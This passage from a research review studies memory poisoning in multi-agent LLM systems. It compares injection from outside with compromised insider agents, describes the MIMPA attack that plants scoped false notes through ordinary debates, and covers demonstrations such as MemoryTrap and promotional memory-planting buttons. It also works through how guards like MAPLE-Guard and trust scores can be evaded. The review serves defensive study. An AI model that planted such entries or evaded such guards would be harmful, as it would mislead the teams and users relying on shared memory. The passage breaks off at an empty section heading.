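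The scoring also shows what a check at the entrance can miss. The middle version of AM-Sentry calculates risk as

$$V = t \times (1 - o),$$

where $t$ is higher for entries that tell the agent what to do and $o$ is higher for trusted sources. It rejects anything with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction ($t = 1$) in an untrusted email ($o = 0.2$) scores 0.8 and fails. The same instruction in a colleague's email ($o = 0.8$) scores 0.2 and passes. New contact details ($t = 0.1$) score at most 0.1 whoever sends them, and plain facts score zero, so a false account number would pass this check even from a stranger. A separate score for usefulness and reliability might still stop it, but the middle version admitted 70% to 84% of the polite attacks with Gemini. The strictest version asks directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, but it too gives internal contacts a high trust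 score.

### Demonstrations and real use

Security researchers have shown that such attacks work on commercial products. In an attack it calls MemoryTrap, Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that the effect carried over into every project and session and survived restarts. The poisoned agent gave developers insecure advice. A member of the Cisco team explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* that a routine developer workflow was enough to trigger the attack. In version 2.1.50, after Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed the capability that the attack relied on.

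MemoryTrap was a demonstration, and it may have needed more than hostile text. According to a summary of press coverage on daily.dev, the attack began with a script that runs automatically when a developer installs a software package. An attacker who can run a script on the developer's computer already has more access than one who can only send an email.

Companies have used a simpler technique for profit. Microsoft (2026) searched links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional claims in the memory of AI assistants. The links were typically behind buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools for creating such buttons were freely available. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread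 AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-written summary, gives the number of companies as over 50, which may be a mix-up with the number of prompts.

Microsoft stresses that every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. It counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. The figures show that outsiders try to write to AI memory at some scale, but not how often they succeed or whether criminals also try. Yang and colleagues cite one possible criminal case, cryptocurrency-stealing software hidden in 34 packages, which the security company Socket reported in May 2026, but they give no figures for its effect on agents' memories.

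The button trick also doesn't fit neatly with the outside-content studies, because the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Dash and colleagues rule out attackers who can send messages through the user's channel, and AM-Sentry's middle version gives the user's own statements the highest possible trust.

### Which studies assume an insider

The assumptions in published work do not show that a compromised member is the standard threat model for shared memory, although supporters of the insider view sometimes treat it as such.

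| Attacker assumed | Studies |
|---|---|
| A member agent | Xiong and colleagues; Nakamura and colleagues; Ahn and Chang; Sun and colleagues; Cai and colleagues |
| Another user of the same memory | Dong and colleagues; Sunil and colleagues; *MemPoison* |
| Another principal or the author of a document | *SAFE-Mem* |
| An outsider who deceives honest agents | Torres and colleagues; Dash and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Lupinacci and colleagues; Zha and Wang |
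| Someone with direct access to the store | AgentPoison |

Only five of these 15 works start with a hostile member agent. The list is a selection, and that share is probably higher than in the wider literature, because researchers who study teams of agents have more reason to consider a hostile member.

Some researchers exclude insiders outright. Dash and colleagues exclude both privileged attackers and shared stores. Among proposed defences, TMA-NM does not cover memory shared between agents, and memorywire does not cover hijacked trusted agents. Torres and colleagues never mention hostile agents, but they assume sound software and secure accounts, which rules out such agents. These exclusions set the scope of the work and do not imply that insiders are rare.

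### Where the two threats meet

Supporters of the insider view can accept this evidence and still reply that a deceived agent writes with an insider's permissions. An honest researcher agent fooled by a forged email leaves the buyer agent the same false entry that a hostile researcher agent would. Idan Habler of Cisco, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), says that agents that share memories transfer trust as well as data, so one agent inherits whatever another has picked up. He warns of "trust laundering", in which untrusted material becomes hard to trace once mixed with trusted material. Protecting the buyer from false entries therefore guards against both deceived and hostile agents.

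This reply is right about the store, but it does not settle where to focus first. Screening outside text can stop a false entry before any agent relies on it, and a company that builds and runs all its own agents may have few hostile agents other than those compromised by outside text. A company whose shared memory also accepts entries from contractors' or customers' agents cannot assume this. The two views also differ on whether screening can recognise a plausible falsehood, which existing filters mostly fail to do, and on whether checking every entry again when an agent reads it would reduce usefulness too much.

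They also disagree about which threat is more common, and better incident data could answer that. Microsoft's count covers one kind of outside attempt, and none of the studies in the table counts hostile member agents in real deployments. Operators would have to trace each confirmed false entry to its source and report the results for a known number of systems over a fixed period. Where the source was unclear, they could restore the agent that wrote the entry to its earlier state and repeat the task several times without the outside text. If the false entry stopped appearing, the text had probably deceived an honest agent. Otherwise, they would have to examine the agent's model, tools, operator and older memories, since an email from months before might still be the cause.

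They would also need to audit random samples of stored entries. A keyword search can find dozens of similar promotional links but would miss a single false note from a trusted agent. Counting only the incidents people noticed would therefore make outside attacks look more common than they are.

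## Whether stored entries give an insider more influence than conversation

A compromised agent can mislead its team without using shared memory. In the supplier case, the researcher could have told the buyer about the new bank account directly. Shared memory is a separate threat only if stored entries have effects that conversation does not, such as persuading agents that would reject the same claim from a colleague, or continuing to mislead them after the insider has left. Ahn and Chang tested both possibilities and found a large advantage for stored entries. However, they compared these entries with insiders that had no training in persuasion, and trained insiders are much harder to resist.

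### Insiders that only talk

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested an insider in a coordination game. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o and one insider started at random whole numbers from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent posted a short message and moved to a new number. The honest agents succeeded if they all met on one number within ten rounds. Sun and colleagues instructed each honest agent to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and ran 50 games with each of ten mixes of these instructions.

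Without an insider, the honest agents met in 95% of games. An insider with a malicious prompt lowered this to 86%, and one trained by trial and error lowered it to 83%. The gap between the two insiders could be chance, since the trained one did more damage in only five of the ten mixes of honest agents. When two honest agents were stubborn and one was neutral, they met more often with an insider than without. The trained insider had little opportunity to persuade anyone, because it only chose a number, which software inserted into a ready-made message.

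In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider to choose its words as well. They trained a small language model on logs of past discussions to imitate the honest agents. The insider practised against this model, so it needed little contact with the real team. In a live debate, the insider drafts eight messages each round, uses the model to predict how the honest agents would respond to each, and sends the most promising one.

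Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, debated 400 questions with this insider over three rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions that require step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy of the honest agents' final answers fell from 68.9% without an insider to 25.4% with one. Most of the damage came from training and planning. Without either, an insider with the same base model and a malicious prompt lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. The strongest earlier persuasion attack that Ju and colleagues tried lowered it to 42.8%. Their insider also worked on four sets of questions it had not been trained on, cutting accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points.

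They also repeated the number game, and the trained insider lowered the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. Persuasion explains less of this result, because an insider that always moved to the end of the line farthest from the others, and sent an ordinary message to support the move, lowered the rate to 24.4%.

The game also showed that an insider's influence through conversation depends on direct contact with other agents, a limit that does not apply to stored entries. In one version, agents could see only the positions and messages of their neighbours. An insider connected to all five honest agents lowered the rate of agreement from 38% to 18%, but an insider connected to only one of them did not lower it.

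The debates probably exaggerate how much an insider could sway a stronger team through conversation. One of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible, and all of them wrote only a few sentences per round. In one example, a neutral agent had correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10, but gave up its answer when the insider insisted on 12. When Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without an insider, accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%. They did not test whether an insider could adapt to this training.

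### How an insider plants an entry by doing its job

Ahn and Chang call their attack MIMPA, short for Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack. A team of three agents, one of them an insider, debates each question over two rounds. The agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. The majority answer after revision becomes the team's answer. In each test, the team works through ten questions before the target question, which the insider tries to make it get wrong. The shared memory starts empty and fills up along the way.

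Ahn and Chang drew 100 target questions from each of three collections. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions and here offers two options per question, and MedMCQA, which contains questions from medical entrance exams. The insider knows all the questions in advance and which wrong answer it should promote, but nobody tells it the right one. The attack has four steps:

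1. The insider picks up to three of the ten earlier questions, choosing those that most resemble the target.
2. It answers them correctly but adds an unrelated note to its reasoning. The note describes the target question, presents a false claim as a correction to outdated guidance, and limits the correction to that question.
3. The note does not affect the question at hand, so the team usually answers correctly. The system then saves the debate, including the note, as a poisoned entry.
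4. When the target question arrives, the system retrieves similar past debates and shows them to all three agents. The insider points out that the note applies and argues for the wrong answer.

### The simple store and G-Memory

The attack was tested on two kinds of memory. The simple store saves a debate only if the team's answer matches the answer key, and it returns the three past debates most similar to the current one. The agents see these debates word for word, with a statement that each was kept because the team had reached a verified success.

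*G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is more selective. Teams of agents produce transcripts up to ten times as long as a single agent's, and pasting these whole into a prompt is of little use, so G-Memory organises past work in three linked layers. The lowest holds the transcripts, including which remark led to which. The middle layer holds past questions, marked as solved or failed and linked to related ones. The top layer holds general lessons, each linked to the questions that support it.

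For a new question, G-Memory first finds a small set $S$ of similar past questions and then adds their direct neighbours in the middle layer, written $N(S)$:

$$\tilde{S} = S \cup N(S).$$

The system collects every lesson supported by at least one question in $\tilde{S}$. It uses a language model to pick the most relevant transcripts and cut them down to their essential exchanges, then selects from the lessons and shortened transcripts according to each agent's role. After the task, it adds the new transcript and question and draws new lessons from them.

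Such a memory can be very useful. In the best case that Zhang and colleagues report, adding G-Memory raised a team's success at simulated household tasks from 58.2% to 79.1%. Designers therefore have a good reason to reuse past collaboration, and they would lose this benefit if they removed shared memory.

Ahn and Chang used the official G-Memory software with a small change to fit their debates. Each agent received one successful past debate and three lessons.

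### The same claim in conversation and in memory

Ahn and Chang ran the attack in two reduced forms to separate the effect of memory from that of conversation. In the conversation-only form, the insider plants nothing in memory but makes the same false claim while the team debates the target question. In the entry-only form, the insider plants the note earlier, and an honest agent replaces the insider for the target question.

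The attack success rate is the share of target questions on which the team switched to the insider's chosen answer, counting only questions the team answered correctly without an attack.

| Model | Memory | Questions | Full attack | Claim in conversation only | Stored entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Simple store | MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Simple store | TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 18.1% | 60.2% |
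| GPT-5.4-nano | Simple store | MedMCQA | 79.1% | 11.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | G-Memory | MMLU-Pro | 22.2% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 34.2% | 25.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | G-Memory | MedMCQA | 39.5% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | Simple store | MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | Simple store | TruthfulQA | 92.6% | 2.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | Simple store | MedMCQA | 89.9% | 7.6% | 64.6% |
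| Gemma4-31B | G-Memory | MMLU-Pro | 49.4% | 4.7% | 15.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 53.2% | 3.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | G-Memory | MedMCQA | 53.2% | 6.3% | 19.0% |

In the first row, the team had answered 83 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack. The full attack changed 27 of those answers to the insider's choice, the stored entry alone changed 19, and the spoken claim changed 3. The entry alone had more effect than the spoken claim in 11 of the 12 rows, even though no insider was present to argue for it.

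The voting rule makes that result more impressive. An insider that joins the debate also votes, so it needs to persuade only one of the two honest agents. When an honest agent replaces the insider, the entry has to mislead two of three honest agents. Some of the full attack's advantage over the entry alone therefore comes from the insider's vote, not its arguments.

Ahn and Chang also tried two conversational attacks from earlier research. In the MAC Attack, the insider argues for the wrong answer and rebuts its teammates' objections. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the insider's job description so that the insider introduces subtle errors while appearing to do its work. Neither exceeded 20.3% on GPT-5.4-nano or 8.9% on Gemma4-31B.

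Gemma resisted persuasion in conversation better than the smaller GPT model but was more vulnerable to the full attack in every setting. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that is hard to sway in debate will be equally hard to sway through its memory.

### Where the attack succeeds or fails

Ahn and Chang divide the full attack into three stages. For MMLU-Pro with GPT-5.4-nano and the simple store, the rates multiply to the overall result:

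$$0.988 \times 0.866 \times 0.380 = 0.325.$$

In 82 of 83 cases, the system saved at least one debate that contained the note (the storage rate). It retrieved at least one of these poisoned entries for the target question in 71 of those 82 cases (a retrieval rate of 0.866). The team then gave the insider's chosen answer in 27 of those 71 (an influence rate of 0.380).

Storage rates were about 95% or more in every setting, so storage hardly limited the attack. On MMLU-Pro, the main obstacle was influence, perhaps because agents can work out the answers to many exam questions. The influence rate was over 80% on the other two collections, where the answer more often depends on knowing a fact. The supplier's account number is closer to those cases, since the buyer cannot work out the right number by reasoning.

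With G-Memory, GPT-5.4-nano's retrieval rate fell to between 51% and 58%, perhaps partly because this setup showed agents one past debate instead of three. On MMLU-Pro, the influence rate was slightly higher than with the simple store, so most of the protection there came from fewer poisoned entries reaching the agents.

### One agent's claim as the team's experience

Ahn and Chang attribute the advantage of stored entries to a change in provenance. In conversation, the other agents can see which agent made a false claim and can challenge that agent. When they later retrieve the claim from memory, it appears as part of a debate that the team got right, even though that success confirmed only the team's answer to an earlier question, not the insider's note.

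The transcripts support this explanation, as they include agents that had the right answer but deferred to what looked like the team's experience. One question asked who said "Let them eat cake". When the insider simply claimed it was Marie Antoinette, an honest agent objected that Rousseau had attributed the remark to an unnamed princess, and the team answered correctly. With the poisoned entry in the prompt, an honest agent still observed that there was no reliable evidence for Marie Antoinette, but it followed the entry anyway. In another case, an agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the entry appeared to cover the question.

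Ahn and Chang then measured the honest agents' confidence on the 255 questions that the team answered correctly without an attack. They used Gemma4-31B because GPT-5.4-nano does not provide its output probabilities. They supplied the opening words of an answer and recorded the probability that Gemma4-31B assigned to each option before it wrote any reasoning.

With a poisoned entry in memory, the honest agents gave the insider's chosen answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before hearing from the insider. In the second round, that probability rose to 0.86 if the insider pointed to the entry and was 0.59 if there was no insider. When the insider made the claim only in conversation, the agents gave the insider's answer a probability of 0.03 and the correct answer 0.97.

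For one medical question, they also compared the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of its prompt. The agent gave the planted note 2.6 times as much attention per word-piece as the rest of the retrieved memory. That fits the explanation, but a single question is weak evidence, and attention weights do not show why a model chose its answer.

Other differences between memory and conversation could explain some of the effect. The honest agents read the stored note before answering, but heard the spoken claim only after committing to an answer. The note could also appear in several retrieved debates, which would make it look like repeated advice.

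Wording also made a difference. The stored note described the question it applied to and restricted its claim to that question, while the spoken claim did neither. When Ahn and Chang reduced the note to the bare claim, the full attack's success rate on MMLU-Pro with GPT-5.4-nano and the simple store fell from 32.5% to 20.5%. This is still far above the spoken claim's 3.6%, so wording cannot explain the whole gap.

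The experiments did not include an entry with the same text but an honest label, such as "one agent's unverified remark", so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the team's apparent success and how much from timing and repetition. A designer could change the label if it is responsible, but if timing matters more, it might help to have agents answer once before they see any memories.

The explanation also assumes that agents will question another agent that makes a false claim, but they may not. When Ju and colleagues had a language model read each finished debate and name the insider, if there was one, it identified their trained insider in only 13% of debates. Knowing which agent made a claim helps little if nobody suspects that agent.

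### When the spoken claim did better

The exception in the table is TruthfulQA with GPT-5.4-nano and G-Memory, where the stored entry alone succeeded on 11 of 79 questions (13.9%) and the spoken claim on 20 (25.3%). In the full attack, a poisoned entry reached the agents on only 40 of the 79 questions, while an insider in the debate can speak on every question and also has a vote.

Each TruthfulQA question had only one wrong option, which adds some uncertainty because any ordinary mistake by the team counted as a success for the insider. Ahn and Chang ran each condition once, so they could not measure how often the team would have changed its answer without an attack. The exception did not recur on Gemma4-31B, where the entry alone succeeded on 16.0% of questions and the spoken claim on 3.2%.

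Even so, the exception should not be dismissed as noise. When Ahn and Chang reduced the note to the bare claim in this setting, the full attack succeeded on 25.3% of questions, the same rate as the spoken claim. Apart from the note's extra wording, memory gave the insider no measurable advantage here. If the system seldom retrieves a stored entry, even a very persuasive one can do less harm than an agent that takes part in every decision.

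### How far these results apply

The comparison's biggest weakness is its evidence on conversation. Ahn and Chang did not train the insiders that used conversation, and in a two-round debate teammates read only one message from them before voting. Ju and colleagues trained an insider that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 43.5 percentage points with three messages and no use of memory. The full MIMPA attack in the simple store lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the same benchmark by 31 points, from 83% to 52%, and Gemma4-31B's by 72 points.

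These figures do not show which method is stronger, because the studies used different models, team sizes and ways of counting votes. However, they show that an insider can exceed 3.6% by talking. MIMPA might also achieve more, since its insider used a fixed pattern for its notes and did not refine them through practice.

The memory was also tiny. After ten questions, it held at most ten debates, and the simple store returned three of them. Even if the insider had planted its note in three debates at random, the chance that at least one was among the three most relevant would have been

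$$1 - \frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{35}{120} \approx 0.708.$$

In a store of 1,000 debates, the same calculation gives less than 1%. An insider that chooses its debates carefully would do much better, as GPT-5.4-nano did in these tests when it raised the chance from 71% to 96%. But in a larger store its entries would compete with many more genuine ones, including correct entries on the same subject, which appeared to protect an agent in a small test by Sunil and colleagues.

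The insider also knew in advance which questions the team would face and in what order. An office agent seldom knows this much, although some work is predictable. The researcher in the supplier case only needed to know that the company would eventually pay that supplier again, not when the next invoice would arrive.

Deciding what to store required the true answer, which a working team usually does not have. This requirement could hinder an attacker, because the insider had to answer correctly to get into memory, but it could also help, because the system could present the saved debates as verified successes. The workplace assistants in *MemPoison* instead extract facts continuously from a shared conversation. An insider there would not have to help with a task first, but its claim would lack the credibility of a verified success.

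All the tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the agents could only choose an option, without looking anything up. Tools might make a team harder to fool, because an agent could check a false claim against an outside source. They might also make each mistake more harmful, because an agent could make a payment before anyone disagreed.

Each result comes from a single run. With 83 questions in the first row, one changed answer moves the rate by 1.2 percentage points. The gap between 3 and 27 questions is too large to plausibly be chance, but small differences between rows mean little. A separate auditing model reduced the attack's success without eliminating it, and the majority vote was unreliable when all the voters had read the same poisoned entry.

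### A test with teams that use tools

A better test would give both kinds of insider the same team and the same amount of training, then measure what the honest agents do. The household and science simulations that Zhang and colleagues used would be a convenient start because agents act in them over many steps and the simulations report whether they succeed. A simulated purchasing office would be closer to real use. Its agents would have email, supplier records and a payment tool, and they could verify a bank account if they thought to.

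The memory should hold several hundred genuine entries before the attack begins, and the insider should not know which tasks will follow. The system should decide what to save from evidence that a real company would have, such as a user's approval or a completed delivery, and not from an answer key. Researchers could then compare five conditions, with repeated runs of each:

- no insider and no poisoned entries;
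- a trained insider that argues throughout the task but plants nothing in memory;
- a poisoned entry presented as the team's past success, with the insider gone;
- the same entry presented as one agent's unverified remark, with the insider gone;
- the same text as a live message from the insider, delivered before the other agents begin work.

The last three conditions would separate the effect of the label from that of timing. Researchers should record whether the system retrieved each poisoned entry, so that they do not mistake a failed search for scepticism on the agent's part. They should also count harmful actions over the next several dozen tasks, because a single entry can be retrieved many times, whereas an insider has to repeat a claim made in conversation.

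If the trained insider did as much harm per task as the entry, stored text would have no special power to persuade, and the danger of shared memory would come from how long entries last and how many agents they reach. Expiry dates and quick removal would then matter most. If the entry did more harm than the insider only when it appeared as a team success, designers could remove much of the extra harm by labelling entries accurately. If it did more harm than both the insider and the live message under either label, accurate labels would not be enough, and designers would have to restrict what agents may do based on a stored entry.

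## Whether malicious writes can be recognised

If a system could recognise malicious writes and keep them out, honest labels and limits on what an entry may trigger would matter less. A guard, which is software that checks entries before agents use them, can examine an entry's text, the writer's record, and the results of tasks in which agents used the entry. An insider can look normal on all three. The researcher in the supplier case wrote an ordinary sentence about a bank account, had done months of accurate work, and caused no visible failure until the buyer paid the wrong account.

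### Judging an entry by its text

Text checks work well against entries that look like attacks. *MEMSAD* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to sort candidate entries into legitimate and hostile ones, and it caught every hostile entry in the test. *MEMSAD* attributes this result to the blunt commands in those entries and warns that milder wording might get through. The paper's own detector flags entries with unusual embeddings, so it can catch a reworded command if its embedding is still unusual.

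A malicious write can be a false statement that contains no command. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system with a four-stage filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words. When the attacker planted plain falsehoods instead, the same filter let through all 360 of them. The paper concludes that separating false statements from true ones generally takes evidence from outside the text. For example, a guard cannot tell from a supplier's account number alone whose account it is.

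Dash and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent stores an invented network policy because it reads like a real one. They recommend comparing each candidate entry with what the agent is authorised to store and do, rather than with a catalogue of known attacks. That would stop the researcher from recording network policies but not from recording the false account number, because recording supplier details is its job.

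A patient insider can exploit checks that compare an entry with the rest of the store. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can make a forged entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar ones that they become the norm. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this, because they prove that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. The paper tested one defence of each kind, and a compromised but authorised writer got past both.

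### Judging a writer by its record

If the text gives nothing away, a guard can ask how reliable the writer has been. *SuperLocalMemory* describes a memory system that runs on the user's own computer and keeps a trust score for each agent. Every agent starts at 1.0, and each observed signal changes the score:

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \delta \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n\eta},$$

where $t_i$ is the current trust, $\delta$ the size of the signal, $n$ the number of signals so far and $\eta = 0.01$. Good signals add between 0.01, for consistent writes, and 0.02, for a low error rate. Bad signals subtract more: 0.02 for a write that contradicts others, 0.025 for an abnormal burst of activity and 0.03 for flagged content. An agent whose trust falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

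Because the denominator grows with $n$, each new signal counts for less than the last. This keeps an honest agent's score steady, but it also protects an agent that behaves well before turning hostile. If trust cannot exceed 1, the formula blocks a new agent after about 42 contradictory writes in a row, and an agent with 100 earlier good signals after about 84. The researcher needed only one false entry, which would have lowered its trust score by at most 0.02 even if the system had noticed a contradiction.

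The reported results look much better. In each test, ten agents each carried out 200 operations. An agent that wrote poisoned content throughout ended with a trust score of 0.048, while the honest agents averaged 0.946. A "sleeper" agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for the rest fell from 0.902 to 0.249. That was low enough for it to lose its write access, and no honest agent lost theirs.

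These tests did not use the formula above, however. They calculated trust as the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way of estimating a probability from counts of successes and failures, and started each agent at 2/3 instead of 1. If every operation had counted equally, the sleeper would have ended at

$$\frac{2 + 100}{3 + 200} \approx 0.50,$$

well above the blocking threshold. The reported 0.249 must therefore depend on how the test weighted or counted signals, which *SuperLocalMemory* does not spell out. The memories were also synthetic, and both hostile agents kept writing bad content for at least 100 operations. The tests show that the score can expose a persistent poisoner, which is a much easier target than an agent that lies once.

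A simpler calculation shows why a good record gives so much cover. It is an illustration, not a result from any study. Suppose that a guard starts with a uniform Beta prior, which treats every level of reliability as equally likely. After $g$ good writes and $b$ bad ones, trust is

$$\frac{g + 1}{g + b + 2}.$$

After 50 good writes, an agent has a trust of 51/52, or about 0.98. It then takes 51 bad writes to bring its trust below one half, and 119 to bring it below 0.3. These counts assume that the guard recognises each bad write as bad, which text checks struggle to do.

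A designer could make trust easier to lose by counting each bad write as ten. Six bad writes would then push the same agent's trust below one half. But the trust of an honest agent that makes a mistake in one write out of ten would eventually settle at about 0.47, so the guard would distrust it too. Even a steep penalty applies only after the first false entry, and an insider with one target may not need to write another.

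Lowering an agent's trust score also does little about entries the agent has already written. SuperLocalMemory stores the writer's trust score at the time of writing, so a sleeper's first false entry would keep its high score even after the sleeper lost write access. Trust scores do not yet affect the order of search results either.

### Judging an entry by what happens afterwards

Task outcomes can expose a false entry even when it looks plausible and comes from a reliable agent. If tasks keep failing after agents retrieve an entry, the guard can lower its rank or withdraw it. But an agent has to use the entry first, and if that use is a payment, it may do all the damage. Someone also has to notice the failure, and the buyer's payment would count as a success until the real supplier complained of not being paid.

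An agent usually retrieves several entries, so a guard must then decide which one to blame. Xiong and colleagues apply each result to every entry the agents used, though they acknowledge that a success does not show that each entry helped. Ahn and Chang's insider exploited this kind of inference by helping its team succeed.

Some guards monitor what agents do after reading memory. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that uses the log of tool calls and not the stored text. In that log, an attack appears as a memory lookup followed by an action such as sending an email. The paper's subtitle calls the standalone detector "falsified". The detector misses any entry that software places in the prompt automatically, as Lum and Zhang's system does. An honest agent that looks up a colleague's address before emailing them also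 leaves much the same log as an attack.

### How MAPLE-Guard combines the signals

Xiong and colleagues built MAPLE-Guard, which draws on text, record and outcomes together and checks an entry at four points in its path. It gives each entry $m$ a risk score

$$r(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\, r_k(m),$$

in which each $r_k$ is a component between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

| Component | What raises it | Weight |
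|---|---|---|
| Provenance | An external, imported or unverified source | 0.24 |
| Lineage | Signs that the entry came from a tool or passed between agents | 0.20 |
| Self-claimed success | Phrases claiming that the content is verified or correct | 0.14 |
| Instruction | Wording that tells agents to reuse or prioritise the entry | 0.14 |
| Answer binding | Wording that points to a particular answer option | 0.12 |
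| Trigger | Unusual cue words, especially when the query resembles the entry | 0.10 |
| Cluster | Many retrieved entries that favour the same answer | 0.04 |
| Writer distrust | Low trust in the agent that wrote the entry | 0.02 |

The scorer uses fixed phrase lists and simple arithmetic rather than a language model, so it needs little compute. Xiong and colleagues fixed the weights in advance and do not claim they are optimal. They put 44% of the weight on provenance and lineage so that an entry with a suspicious history still scores high when its text looks harmless.

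When an agent writes an entry, MAPLE-Guard rejects it if it contains passwords or similar secrets. It quarantines riskier entries, keeping them in the store but inactive. It rewrites some others, adding a notice that the content is unverified and lowering their trust, and accepts the rest.

At retrieval, the guard ranks entries by relevance, past usefulness, trust and risk, and withholds any with a risk of 0.48 or more. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that without such a step, a convincing false entry can rank as high as a genuine one.

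Promotion has the strictest limits because it exposes an entry to the whole team. The guard blocks promotion if the entry's risk is 0.34 or more, its trust is below 0.62, or its source is external. Before another agent reuses a shared entry, a final check confirms that the agent is within the entry's scope and that the entry is still active.

After each task, the guard updates the entries that the agents used. An entry's usefulness $\rho$ becomes

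$$\rho_{n+1} = 0.8\,\rho_n + 0.2\,R_n,$$

where $R_n$ is $+1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. Its trust rises by 0.03 after a success and falls by 0.05 after a failure.

The supplier note would probably pass all these checks. Suppose the system marks the note as unverified and the researcher has the default level of trust. Provenance then contributes $0.24 \times 0.24 \approx 0.058$ and writer distrust $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. A plain sentence with no claims or instructions adds nothing, so the total is about 0.07. In one of the test setups, an entry from a successful task starts with a trust of 0.78, and the note would qualify because the researcher compared the glassware prices correctly. The promotion check would have refused the account number if the system had recorded it as coming from an outside page, but it would also have refused a genuine change of account from the same page.

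### What the MAPLE-Guard tests found

In their main tests, Xiong and colleagues had teams of eight agents, three of them hostile, work on 200 tasks over three rounds. They used two models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Gemma 4 31B, and five sets of tasks, each paired with one existing attack. They measured "defence success", the share of tasks on which at least half or a majority of the honest agents (depending on the tasks) were right in the last round. They also measured "retrieval damage", the share of honest agents' final outputs that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry. Neither measure shows whether the attacker got the result it wanted.

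In the most informative test, Xiong and colleagues examined whether acting before retrieval helps by comparing the full guard with a version that had the same risk score, metadata and feedback but could only filter entries at retrieval. They ran both with Gemma on tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of phone and computer apps, in which the agents had to choose the right action. Two further versions kept all four checks but removed some of the feedback from earlier tasks.

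| Version of the guard | Defence success | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval filtering only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All checks, usefulness not updated | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All checks, no correctness feedback | 67.7% | 16.3% |

With the same information available, checking entries along their whole path worked much better than filtering them at the end. The size of the advantage depended heavily on which agents could exchange messages. The extra checks raised defence success from 41.8% to 82.5% when the agents formed a chain, but only from 79.5% to 86.8% when they formed a tree. Each arrangement had a single run, so some of this variation could be chance.

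In a separate test, on questions about long conversation histories, Xiong and colleagues removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check, which applies when private entries become shared, did the most harm. Defence success fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and retrieval damage rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. A designer who can include only one careful check would do well to put it at this step.

### The weaknesses of MAPLE-Guard

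The feedback in these tests came from the benchmark's answer key, which a company would not have. Without correctness feedback, the full guard's defence success fell to 67.7%, barely better than the 65.0% for a retrieval filter that still received feedback. Xiong and colleagues did not test retrieval filtering without feedback, so it is unclear how much the earlier checks add in that case. Real feedback would fall somewhere between the answer key and no feedback. A purchasing team, for example, does learn that a payment went astray, but often weeks later.

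MAPLE-Guard's gains were also small in larger teams. It reduced retrieval damage from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50 agents. The share of hostile agents was the same as before, so their number grew with the team.

PIGuard, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection, beat MAPLE-Guard in some settings even though it screened only the text of retrieved entries. Against attacks on tool use with Gemma, PIGuard's defence success was 60.5%, compared with 33.3% for MAPLE-Guard, and it also allowed less retrieval damage. On the long conversation histories, PIGuard had higher defence success with both models but allowed more damage.

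On the AppWorld tasks with Gemma, PIGuard cut retrieval damage from 68.8% to 0.3%, but defence success only rose from 24.1% to 24.8%. Keeping poison out of the prompt is evidently not enough to make a team do its job. Combining PIGuard with MAPLE-Guard helped in both settings where Xiong and colleagues tried it. On the long conversation histories with Gemma, the combination reached 69.6% defence success, compared with 55.4% for PIGuard alone and 42.3% for MAPLE-Guard alone.

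MAPLE-Guard also assumes that the system's provenance records are accurate. An attacker that forged them could evade the guard. An insider might not need to forge anything if it could hide an entry's origin, for example by having a trusted agent summarise it. In one of the five sets of tasks, the test software filled in some of the provenance metadata using the attackers' known roles, which no company would have known. The attackers generally did not know that the guard existed.

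### An auditor that reads the discussion

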